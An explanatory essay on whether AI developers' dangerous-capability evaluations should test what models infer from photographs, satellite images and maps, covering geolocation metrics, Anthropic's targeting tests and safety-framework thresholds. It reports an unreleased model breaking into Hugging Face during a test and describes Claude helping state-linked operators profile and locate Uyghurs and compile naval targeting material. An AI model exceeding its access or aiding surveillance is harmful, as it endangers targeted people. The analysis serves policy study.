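# Should dangerous-capability evaluations test what AI models can infer from photographs, satellite images and maps?

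## What dangerous-capability evaluations do, and what images can reveal

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable serious harm if someone tried to use it that way. Developers of the most capable models run these tests mainly on biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research, and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. Many of these models are multimodal, meaning they take images as well as text. They can often work out where an ordinary photograph was taken, even without location metadata, a task researchers call geolocation. They may also be able to use a satellite image and some map data to work out what a building or site is for. These abilities are useful to a reporter checking a video, but also to a stalker or an intelligence service. Whether developers should test for them in the way they test for help with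 weapons or hacking depends partly on what such tests are for.

### From threat model to release decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the idea. It separated dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure how inclined it is to use its abilities for harm. The paper focused on very large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber offence, persuasion and help with acquiring weapons. The list, which the paper described as non-exhaustive, did not include location inference. It also deliberately excluded generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text.

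*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as one part of a larger process. Developers begin with a threat model, an account of the steps by which a harm might occur, and design tests around the steps where a model might help. They also set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests with a classifier, restricting access and banning accounts. Developers then compare the test results with the threshold to help decide whether and how to release the model.

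Cyber offence is the clearest recent case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the threat model and capability threshold used for one model, GPT-6 Astra. The threat model had two pathways: malicious people using the model to attack well-defended systems, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. A model meets the threshold, which OpenAI calls "Critical", if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a stated goal.

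OpenAI first ran Astra on a benchmark of known software flaws, where it scored 100%. OpenAI's staff worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so they built a second set from 20 more recently discovered serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold.

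In response, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring, and trained the model to refuse more reliably. In a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra turned down 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on September 3, but at launch only a small group of testers was to have the most advanced cyber functions.

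The perfect benchmark score had consequences largely because OpenAI had written down beforehand which abilities would be too dangerous to release without more protection. Such commitments can change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework that contains this threshold.

Even in cyber offence, it takes some judgement to infer real-world harm from a test result. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from first access to final goal. These ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds on one might not succeed against a well-guarded company.

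The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments by how strong a conclusion they can support. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that developers already consider safe. A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific skill whose absence, experts think, is what currently stops people from causing the harm. A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of the harmful task, some with the model and some without, and measures the difference. That difference is the model's marginal uplift, or what a person can do with it beyond what they could do with other available tools. A set of photographs with known locations is good for a relative assessment because it can be used to rank models. Using it for the other kinds would take further argument, since the rankings don't show whether locating the photograph was ever the hard part of doing someone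 harm.

### Three kinds of inference

"What a model can infer from images" covers at least three different tasks, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

The simplest task, working out where a single ordinary photograph was taken, relies mostly on recognition and general knowledge. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a harmless example, a picture of a pub called the Stags Head. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 correctly placed the pub in Cape Town by combining clues in the image with what it knew of the world. Two weaker Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, were misled by a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

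Combining several images to find where a person lives or goes takes a different kind of effort. Suppose a man's album shows the same tram on weekday mornings and the same swimming pool on Saturdays. His weekly routine becomes clear only when the photos are viewed together. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 50 synthetic people, whose albums average 733 photos each. Systems have to reconstruct facts about each owner, such as occupation, city, hobbies and routine, and cite the photos that support each fact. Only about 13% of the records carry key evidence, and the evidence for a typical fact is spread over nearly four separate months. Ten volunteers also checked their own albums for the same structure, and 101 of 120 facts about them emerged only from combining photos, with a median of four photos per fact. *PAL-Bench* isolates the ability to combine evidence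 and doesn't test finding a home address, since every record already includes a coarse location. Systems that recovered some facts about the owner still struggled to work out who the recurring people in the album were.

These two tasks overlap. A single picture can be enough to reveal where someone lives. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) gives the example of a selfie taken to show off a haircut, in which a house number and some architectural detail identify the person's home. Extra pictures also help when the only aim is to locate a single place. *MMDT* (2025) found that two OpenAI models of that time, GPT-4V and GPT-4o, became significantly more accurate as they received more street-level views of the same location.

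The third task is facility identification, which means inferring what a building or site is used for from overhead images, map layers or both. A map layer is a set of mapped features of one kind, such as roads, power lines or building outlines. Some facilities are recognisable from above by their parts. *Aperture* (2026) introduces a dataset of industrial sites in the United States, India and China, based on the reasoning that steel plants and power plants can be identified by recurring components in typical arrangements. Other buildings can't be recognised from above. Li (2026), in *GeoArbiter*, points out that nobody can confirm that a building is a school from the shape of its roof, however clear the image. The same is true of petrol stations. When Li gave models nearby records from OpenStreetMap, a public map, schools and petrol stations were among the places whose identification the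 models most often corrected.

The school example also shows that a test of facility identification could measure two different things. If a public map already labels a building as a school, a model that repeats the label has looked it up and inferred very little. The inference that might cause concern is working out a building's function from its layout, surroundings and connections when no record names that function. A test that mixes the two will report a single accuracy figure for both.

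All three tasks matter for what intelligence agencies call targeting, which means identifying a person or thing of interest and determining where it is at a particular time. Recognising a facility helps with identifying the target, locating a photograph helps with determining where it is, and working through an album may help with both.

### How close is close?

For single photographs, researchers measure the distance along the Earth's surface between a model's guess and the true location, then summarise the distances over many photos. The most important summaries here are the median distance error and the rate within 1 km. Half of a model's guesses fall within the median distance error of the true location. The rate within 1 km is the share of guesses within one kilometre of it. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) explains that the median describes typical performance better than the mean because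 a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate the mean.

The two measures can disagree. Take two invented models, each guessing at five photographs, with the errors sorted from smallest to largest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest error | 0.4 km | 5 km |
| Second | 0.8 km | 12 km |
| Third | 300 km | 40 km |
| Fourth | 900 km | 90 km |
| Largest error | 4,000 km | 700 km |
| **Median distance error** | 300 km | 40 km |
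| **Rate within 1 km** | 40% | 0% |

Model B has a much better median and would be the better choice for sorting holiday pictures by region. But Model A finds a particular street two times in five, while Model B is useless for that task.

Something close to this happens with real models. In Anthropic's test on 6,000 photos from the image-sharing site Flickr, the median error was 384 km for Sonnet 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision), placed 16.7% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 5. A threshold based on median error would treat the two alike, while a threshold of 15% within 1 km would flag only Kimi K3.

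Averaged scores can hide the same thing. One common score, which *X Marks the Spot* also reports, gives each guess 5000 × exp(−d/1492.7) points, where d is the error in kilometres. An error of 1 km scores about 4,997 points and an error of 25 km about 4,917, so guessing the wrong town instead of the right neighbourhood loses less than 2% of the maximum score. This scoring is reasonable for comparing geolocation systems across the whole world, but it is a poor measure of the risk to anyone's privacy.

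The rate within 1 km also has weaknesses. Researchers conventionally call one kilometre "street level", but a circle of that radius covers about three square kilometres, which in a city can hold thousands of homes. The rate also doesn't measure whether a user could tell the hits from the misses. Model A's two good guesses are much less useful to a stalker who can't distinguish them from its three bad ones. Neither measure applies directly to the other two tasks, because their result is a fact about a person's life or the function of a building, and there may be no distance to report.

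### Inferring, disclosing and causing harm

A model that can locate a photograph may still decline to say where it was taken, depending on its training, its instructions and any filters the developer has added. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish the limits of a model's capability from its refusals, since either can cause a low score. Scores can therefore differ between versions of the same model. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra are for the version with special access for defenders, not the one ordinary users get.

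A model's ability also varies with the tools it can use. *Not Where You Think* (2026) notes that models with tools such as web search can check their reasoning against outside knowledge. Anthropic's photo test allowed no tools or reverse image search, so its figures describe how the models perform unaided.

A disclosure test instead measures what location detail a model reveals in a given situation. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) describes one version, in which researchers show a model a photo, ask where it was taken, and tell it to choose an appropriate level of detail to disclose. They then press for more specific answers and, in a separate condition, try to override the model's restraint altogether. The exact location is the helpful answer for a photo of a famous cathedral but probably not for one of a stranger's front door,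 even though the request may be word for word the same. A model with excellent geolocation ability could do well on this test, while one with mediocre ability could do badly by revealing every guess it makes.

Disclosing a location does not always cause harm. Nobody is worse off when someone learns where their grandfather posed for a picture in 1950. A wrong answer can still do damage if it sends an angry person to the wrong house. Whether disclosure leads to harm depends on the user's intentions, what else they know about the person, and whether they could have found the place anyway. Only the last of these concerns marginal uplift, and Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations do not measure uplift directly.

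### What it would mean to "cover" these skills

A developer could cover location inference in at least three ways, which ask very different things of it.

It could *measure and publish*, which means running the tests and reporting the results without committing in advance to any response. Anthropic's September 2026 report does this for photo geolocation. It gives results for several of the company's own and other developers' models, but names no level at which anything would change. The company did introduce new classifiers against misuse in the broader area of surveillance and weapons development, so a developer can add safeguards without first setting a threshold for them.

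It could *monitor without a threshold* by naming the capability in its safety policy and committing to keep assessing it, while admitting that it doesn't yet know where to set a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes two precedents, both as of December 2025. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to keep assessing cyber operations because the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". OpenAI had a list of "Research Categories", including nuclear and radiological threats, for capabilities that called for work but did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking.

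Or it could *set a threshold that triggers safeguards*, as OpenAI did for cyber offence. This is by far the most demanding option, because the developer has to choose a measure and a level, defend both, and be ready to delay or restrict a model that crosses the threshold.

Developers could measure and publish what their models can infer from images, commit to monitoring it, or fix in advance a level at which stronger safeguards apply. An objection to one of these is not always an objection to the others. Someone who thinks no distance in kilometres would make a sensible threshold may still want the numbers published for each new model. The right choice may also differ by task, because a developer might have good reason to set a threshold for identifying facilities but only publish results for holiday snapshots. So the question of which option developers should choose has to be asked separately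 for ordinary photographs, for collections of images of one person's life, and for facilities seen from above.

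## The case for treating location inference as a dangerous capability

The fullest argument for testing these skills as dangerous capabilities comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the group behind the Flickr photo test. In its September 2026 post, Anthropic argues that what protects most people from being tracked down "is not secrecy so much as cost". Many of their details are free online, more are sold cheaply, and a hostile intelligence service may well hold still more. But someone has to search this material, notice that two scraps concern the same person and put them together, and analysts who can do that are scarce and expensive. Anthropic makes the same claim about facilities and government programmes.

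### When analysts' time stops being scarce

Suppose an office employs ten analysts, and a thorough profile of one person takes an analyst a week. The office can profile about 500 people a year, so it picks the 500 it cares about most. If a profile takes an hour instead, the same staff can complete about 20,000 a year. The office would never have reached the person ranked 15,000th before, but now it can profile her even if she has posted nothing new and no secret about her has leaked.

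Anthropic expects two kinds of attacker to gain. Individuals and small groups could do work that was previously beyond them. Well-resourced agencies can already do this work, but they would mainly do more of it, because they hold data they have never had the staff to exploit. The two gains require different evidence. To show that novices gain, a test has to find that people with the model succeed where people without it fail. For a large agency, it may be enough to show that the model does competent work quickly, even if a trained analyst would do it better.

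For photographs, *GEO-Detective* (2026) gives some independent support to the worry about novices. It presents an AI agent that combines a model's reasoning with tools such as reverse image search. It starts from the premise that older methods of geolocation required expert effort, while current models let ordinary users do it accurately.

Even with AI analysis, an agency with 20,000 profiles still needs officers to follow or arrest anyone. Anthropic expects material limits to keep holding back many attackers. Online monitoring and harassment take far less manpower, so the argument is stronger for these harms than for physical harm.

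### "Find" and "fix"

Military planners break an attack into steps called a kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Anthropic's targeting tests cover finding and fixing. Finding means picking out a person, account, vehicle or facility and learning who or what it is and why it matters. Fixing means locating it in place and time precisely enough to collect more intelligence on it or disrupt its activities. This work comes at the start of the intelligence cycle and takes up a lot of an agency's labour.

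Working out where a photograph was taken is one way to find someone. Anthropic also tested whether models can find people by linking their accounts or identify them from their writing. It ran no targeting test with satellite images or maps, so the post has no test results to support its claims about facilities.

### Linking accounts

For the account-linking test, Anthropic had a model write WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook posts for invented people in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The model under test has to work out which accounts belong to the same person and sort the people into targets with useful information, their close associates and bystanders. The difficulty of the 200 tasks (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard) depends on factors such as the number of accounts and how thin the evidence connecting them is.

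Anthropic scores both jobs by F1, which combines precision and recall. For linking, precision is the share of a model's proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the true links that it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a model whose links are 90% correct but which finds only half of the true ones scores 64%. A model can't score well by linking everything to everything, or by proposing only the one link most likely to be correct.

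Mythos Preview scored highest at both linking and sorting people into categories. The best possible linking score is probably below 100%, because the synthetic material makes perfect linking very unlikely. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, roughly matched the leaders on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which have more noise and characters who take more care to hide. Scores for sorting people into categories were closer together, and K3 was about level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

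The invented posts are more repetitive and stilted than real ones. Anthropic uses the results to compare the models, not to estimate how well any of them would do on real accounts.

The time figures are probably more useful here than the ranking. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read the median task, which contains about 37,000 words. Mythos Preview took roughly 11 minutes on average to read and assess a task of that length. This is the post's most direct evidence for the labour argument. Scores from human analysts on the same tasks would strengthen it, because a fast assessment saves labour only if it is good enough to act on.

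### Locating people from what they write

The text test uses tweets by real people. They come from GeoText, a public dataset of tweets posted in 2010 by 9,475 users, which includes the coordinates of each tweet and replaces users' handles with codes. Anthropic took the portion reserved for testing and defined each person's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they tweeted most. This left 1,697 people with an identifiable home. Models saw one week of each person's posts, without the coordinates, and had to locate the home. They could use a search tool, but a monitor blocked any query that contained a user's code or a run of words copied from their posts.

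The tweets have been public for so long that a model might have memorised them. Anthropic checked by giving each model only the codes of 185 other users. The models' median errors ranged from 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from answering "New York City" every time. The models did far better when they could read the posts.

| | Median distance from home | Share of users for whom the model ran a search |
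|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | over 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | over 99% |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 km | over 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 31.0 km | 87% |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | over 99% |
| Always answering "New York City" | 727 km | – |

A guess that is off by 20 km is often in the right metropolitan area but the wrong part of it. For 135 people, or 8%, at least one of the six models reliably guessed within 1 km of home, so the share for any single model can't be higher than that. Anthropic then looked at what had revealed these people's locations. Ninety-five had more or less stated where they lived, by naming a hall of residence, a venue, a street or a zip code. Another 17 had left clues such as slang, local radio, transit lines and sports teams. Anthropic attributes the remaining 23 mostly to luck, because the model guessed the middle of the right city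 and the person happened to live nearby.

Inference from indirect clues located only about one person in a hundred to within a kilometre, but the labour argument doesn't depend on clever inference. Somebody who wanted to harass one particular user could read a week of her tweets and notice the name of her dormitory without any help. Reading a week of tweets from 1,697 people to find the 95 who had revealed something like that is a tedious job that used to need staff, and a model can do it for as many people as its user can pay for. The same proportion may not hold today, because people who attached coordinates to their tweets in 2010 may have been more willing to name places than most people are now.

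Anthropic suspects that the test understates what models could do. It expects that models would locate users more accurately if they had unrestricted web search, no limits on identifying people and several rounds to build up a file, and that the gap between the best models and the others might widen. It hasn't tested this and is cautious about whether to. The suspicion is plausible because the models regularly tried to identify users in order to locate them during the test. In one case, a user's memorial post for a grandmother included her surname, and both Mythos models used it to search surname or genealogy records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were still 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

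### Why images matter more in combination

Locating a photograph shows where the camera was, but often not who took the picture or where that person is now. Text can help with both. Account linking can connect an anonymous picture to a name, and a person's posts can narrow the search before the model looks at the picture. A row of brick houses might fit fifty English towns, but if the person who posted it evidently lives in Leeds, the model can rule out the other forty-nine. The picture may then narrow the location from within 20 km to a single street. In Anthropic's photo test, the best model placed almost a quarter of pictures within 1 km without such help, so the test probably understates how useful a photograph is to someone who already has other information about the person.

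That inference goes beyond the evidence, because Anthropic ran its tests separately and never asked a model to combine the tasks. Errors can accumulate across tasks. If a model links accounts correctly 80% of the time and locates photos correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets both right only 64% of the time. But extra evidence can also expose mistakes. For example, a photo from Lyon on the account of someone who supposedly never leaves Leeds suggests that one of the answers is wrong. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

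If most of the danger comes from combining pieces of information, a developer that tests its models only on single holiday pictures is measuring only part of that danger. It would learn more from what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation. The developer would give volunteers, some with a model and some without, a mixed file of posts and pictures about an invented person, then compare how many in each group correctly identified and located that person.

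### What Anthropic has caught people doing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a companion to the tests, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved locating people or places.

The most military of these cases was a reconnaissance effort against US naval forces by a user with links to Iran. Claude helped the user build software for compiling "targeting handbooks" from public information. The material included transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft, a list of websites that expose naval movements, a roster of American personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs, and scripts for querying commercial satellite imagery. This is good evidence that people want to use AI models for targeting, but weak evidence that they want the models to draw inferences from images. As Anthropic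 describes it, Claude wrote code and organised what the code collected. The personnel details came from captions, and writing a script to request satellite images doesn't require interpreting them, so a model that could only read text could probably have done all of it.

An operation against Uyghurs in Syria came closer to the full sequence of finding and fixing. Anthropic judges that its operator was aligned with the Chinese government and, with low confidence, that he or she was a contractor for state security. The operator used other tools to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched identities across platforms, profiled people who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble or separation from their families, and helped to locate particular individuals and Uyghur businesses. The operator, who didn't speak Arabic,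 approached targets in Syrian dialect while Claude translated their replies. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude helped to locate the individuals, but with so much chat to work from, the messages are at least as likely a source as any picture.

Another Chinese operation compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, and mapped religious venues, including their floor plans, facades and structural diagrams. This case is the most concerned with buildings, but the operator already knew what they were for and wanted details about them, so it isn't facility identification. A Chinese security bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. That isn't facility identification either, because organisers of public marches usually announce these things.

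The closest match to Anthropic's own tests was a commercial system. A user whom Anthropic connects with S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each finding. The system put the GeoText exercise to commercial use, though it was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account.

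Most of the work in these cases was text, code and collation, so they support the labour argument much better than the case for testing image skills. The clearest example is the Chinese religious-affairs unit. By Anthropic's account, it once comprised many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI tools make state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but have not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

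Klein's remark weighs slightly against the prediction that cheap analysis will expose people once thought too unimportant to watch. In the cases Anthropic has seen, governments mostly targeted the same dissidents and minorities as before. But they may now be targeting less prominent members of those groups too, since the religious-affairs dossiers covered private citizens as well as cardinals.

The surveillance cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A safeguard that applied only to models as good as Mythos at locating photographs would have missed every case. The cases aren't evidence of how common such misuse is, because Anthropic selected them as the most notable and novel it had found.

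### The civil-liberties argument

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* considers users beyond spies and soldiers. The campaign group wrote it as part of a research project with three universities, and Britain's AISI paid for the work. The group accepts that inferring location from images can help investigative journalists and robotics developers, but its immediate concerns are covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, profiling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, often so that others will harass them). Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) also name stalking as a risk in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, and they expect the models to become more precise.

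Analysts' wages are less of an obstacle for a stalker, who cares about one person and may be willing to spend every evening on her himself. But he might lack the skill to recognise a place from a roofline or a type of street lamp, and a model could supply that. If stalking is the main worry, image skills deserve more attention than they would get based on the cases in Anthropic's threat report.

Privacy International also warns of chilling effects on free expression and assembly. Someone who believes any picture of her can reveal where she was might stay away from a demonstration, or stop posting about one, even if nobody searches for her. This harm depends on what people believe about the models as well as on what the models can do, so measuring a model's location error in kilometres won't capture it. Social media platforms might also infer their users' locations from pictures and make money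 from the data. A dangerous-capability evaluation built around a malicious user would overlook this, since the platform would be an ordinary paying customer.

Privacy International points to gaps in accountability and calls broadly for harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance. Such approaches could include tests by developers, but also enforcement by privacy regulators. The group doesn't mention capability thresholds in its summary of the report, so it would be a stretch to count it as a supporter of them.

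### What Anthropic has committed to

The account-linking and text tests, like the photo test, come with no formal threshold, and the company's main safety policy doesn't supply one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
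- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely;
- automating the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

Weapons development is one of the fields named under automated research, but Anthropic's evaluations for automated research currently cover only AI research. In any case, finding people is different from designing weapons. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July policy as current on December 2, almost three months after the targeting post.

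The company's recent releases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out nine days before the targeting post. Its summary lists chemical and biological risks, automated AI research and alignment as the areas tested under the policy, with cyber tests reported separately. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Fable to everyone.

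A company can take a risk seriously without setting a threshold for it. The July policy also has no separate threshold for cyber offence, yet Anthropic tests for it at length and restricts access to its models' full cyber abilities. The policy also leaves harms that fall short of catastrophe to other rules, such as the usage policy, which bans non-consensual surveillance.

Someone who wanted Anthropic to go further could borrow the reasoning behind its existing threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which applies when a model can substitute for scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to making them. Anthropic's argument about analysts has the same structure, because scarce labour is the barrier and a model supplies it. But the weapons threshold concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and the policy as a whole is about dangers such as existential threats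 and the destabilisation of global systems. A stalker who finds one address does terrible damage to one person, but not harm on that scale. A government able to watch everyone it now lacks the staff to watch might qualify, but that would need a separate argument, and tests on invented protesters and a week of old tweets are not enough to settle the question.

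## The case for leaving location inference outside these frameworks

Most developers that leave location inference out of their safety frameworks have never explained why. They publish lists of the dangers they track, and sometimes the rules for adding to them. Anyone making the case for leaving location inference out has to build it from those lists and rules. OpenAI's rules are unusually explicit, so much of the argument depends on whether location inference meets them.

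### What the frameworks cover

When METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025, the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research. None of the twelve policies listed location inference, and the main documents published since don't either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the dangers the company itself considers most serious and contains the cyber threshold that Astra met. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. The table compares both documents with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's July policy and the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

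| | Risks covered | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber offence; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
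| Google | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | "Severe", with a lower tier for "significant" risks in some areas |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
| California Legislature | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and some other crimes; escape from human control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |

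The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists the same four systemic risks as OpenAI's second document. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. A European regulator could therefore argue that mass location-finding is a systemic risk even though the Code doesn't list it.

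California's definition is narrower than its numerical thresholds alone would make it, because the incident must also involve the model doing one of the three things in the table. Suppose a group uses a model to work out that an unmarked compound is a fuel depot, then bombs it and kills 200 people. The death toll is about four times the legal minimum, but the Act would not count this as a catastrophic risk because the model didn't help to make a CBRN weapon, act without supervision or escape anyone's control.

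According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the Act also exempts information that is already public in substantially the same form, and lawful activity of the federal government. The first exemption would apply if a model repeated a map's label for a building, but probably not if it inferred the building's function. The second would cover an American intelligence agency's lawful use of a model for targeting.

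Anthropic ran the targeting tests, but its other lists of risks are no longer than anyone else's. The document it wrote to comply with California's law covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and what Anthropic calls AI sabotage and loss of control. In June it proposed binding rules for the industry that listed biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The proposal came three months before the targeting post, so it doesn't reflect those results.

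Some frameworks cover harms other than catastrophes. According to METR's comparison, Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale. A company that wanted to include stalking would have some precedent.

OpenAI's list may change. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems, as Constantin reported. The immediate causes were Astra's cyber abilities and an unreleased model that had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's statements since then have focused on problems other than new kinds of misuse. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* covers alignment research, securing research environments and monitoring models' reasoning. *Towards safety cases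 for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety arguments for training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection from training to release. The company had apparently not published a new Preparedness Framework by early December, so the 2025 criteria are still the best guide to what it would add to the list.

### What gets into a system card

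The lists also influence what outsiders learn about a model. OpenAI promises that with each major release it will publish its tests for every category it tracks, usually in a safety report called a system card. The company decides whether to include skills outside those categories.

OpenAI once chose to test geolocation. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, it called the ability a privacy concern but was somewhat reassured that the model usually got no closer than the city. In April 2025, when people began using its o3 model to locate photographs, OpenAI told journalists that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information and monitored for abuse. Neither statement is much help in judging current models. The reassurance from 2023 no longer holds, because the best model in Anthropic's test placed almost a quarter of photos within 1 km of where they were taken.

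Anthropic published those results in a separate post, and its July policy does not require it to repeat the test for its next model. This is a drawback of leaving a skill off the list, even for a company that has shown an interest in it.

### Is there a path to severe harm, and can anyone measure it?

OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Location inference may meet some of these criteria and fail others, and the results differ between finding people and identifying facilities.

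A risk is *plausible* if there is a causal pathway by which frontier AI could enable severe harm. For a stalker, the pathway is short and obvious, but it ends with one victim. Harming thousands would probably require a government or militia that uses a model to find members of a persecuted group and has enough men to act on the results. The operation against Uyghurs in Syria included the early steps of this pathway, though it may have relied mostly on text. For facilities, the pathway is an attack on a site whose importance the attackers wouldn't otherwise have recognised. Both skills meet this criterion, because it requires only that a pathway exist, not that it be likely.

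A risk is *measurable* if developers can test for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Photo geolocation is easy to score, because the answers are known and a computer can check thousands of guesses, but the score may not track the harm. If the share of photos a model can place within 1 km rises from 20% to 30%, nobody knows how many more dissidents a secret police force would find, since the police may rely mainly on phone records and informers.

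OpenAI faces a similar gap between test scores and actual harm in the areas it already tracks. It describes its automated tests as proxies, decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, and can follow up with "deep dives" such as expert testing or laboratory studies. A location test could also have a second stage, perhaps using volunteers and invented targets, so I would not treat the gap as a decisive failure.

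Facilities are harder to test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its fully tracked list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The most sensitive facilities raise the same difficulty. A developer knows the right answers for steel plants and schools, so it can score a model on them. It doesn't know the answers for a covert weapons laboratory, and if it did, publishing the test would reveal them. The developer could use ordinary sites with the map labels removed and hope that the skill carries over. That would be reasonable for comparing models, but it wouldn't show how well they would do on a site that someone has tried to disguise.

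### How many victims make a severe harm?

The biggest obstacle to including location inference is the severity of harm these frameworks require. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A stalker who finds and kills a woman has done something terrible, but a single death falls far below that threshold.

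One reply is that many small harms add up. The Preparedness Framework's definition could cover this, because it doesn't require the thousands of victims to come from one event. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 million people use a model, and each year one in 100,000 of them uses it to find and gravely injure someone he could not otherwise have found. The model would then contribute to 2,000 grave injuries a year, which would meet the definition. But the result depends on the rate of one in 100,000, which nobody has measured. At one in ten million, there would be 20 victims a year. The reply also fails under California's law, which counts each incident separately.

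OpenAI already accepts this kind of argument for cyber offence. A model reaches the "High" cyber threshold, one step below the "Critical" level that Astra met, if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. The risk OpenAI associates with this is more attacks of existing kinds. Anthropic's argument about scarce analysts has the same form. A defender of the current list could answer that one cyberattack can shut down many hospitals at once, while one stalking doesn't make the next one worse. That is true of stalkers, but less true of a government, which can use each person it identifies to find others.

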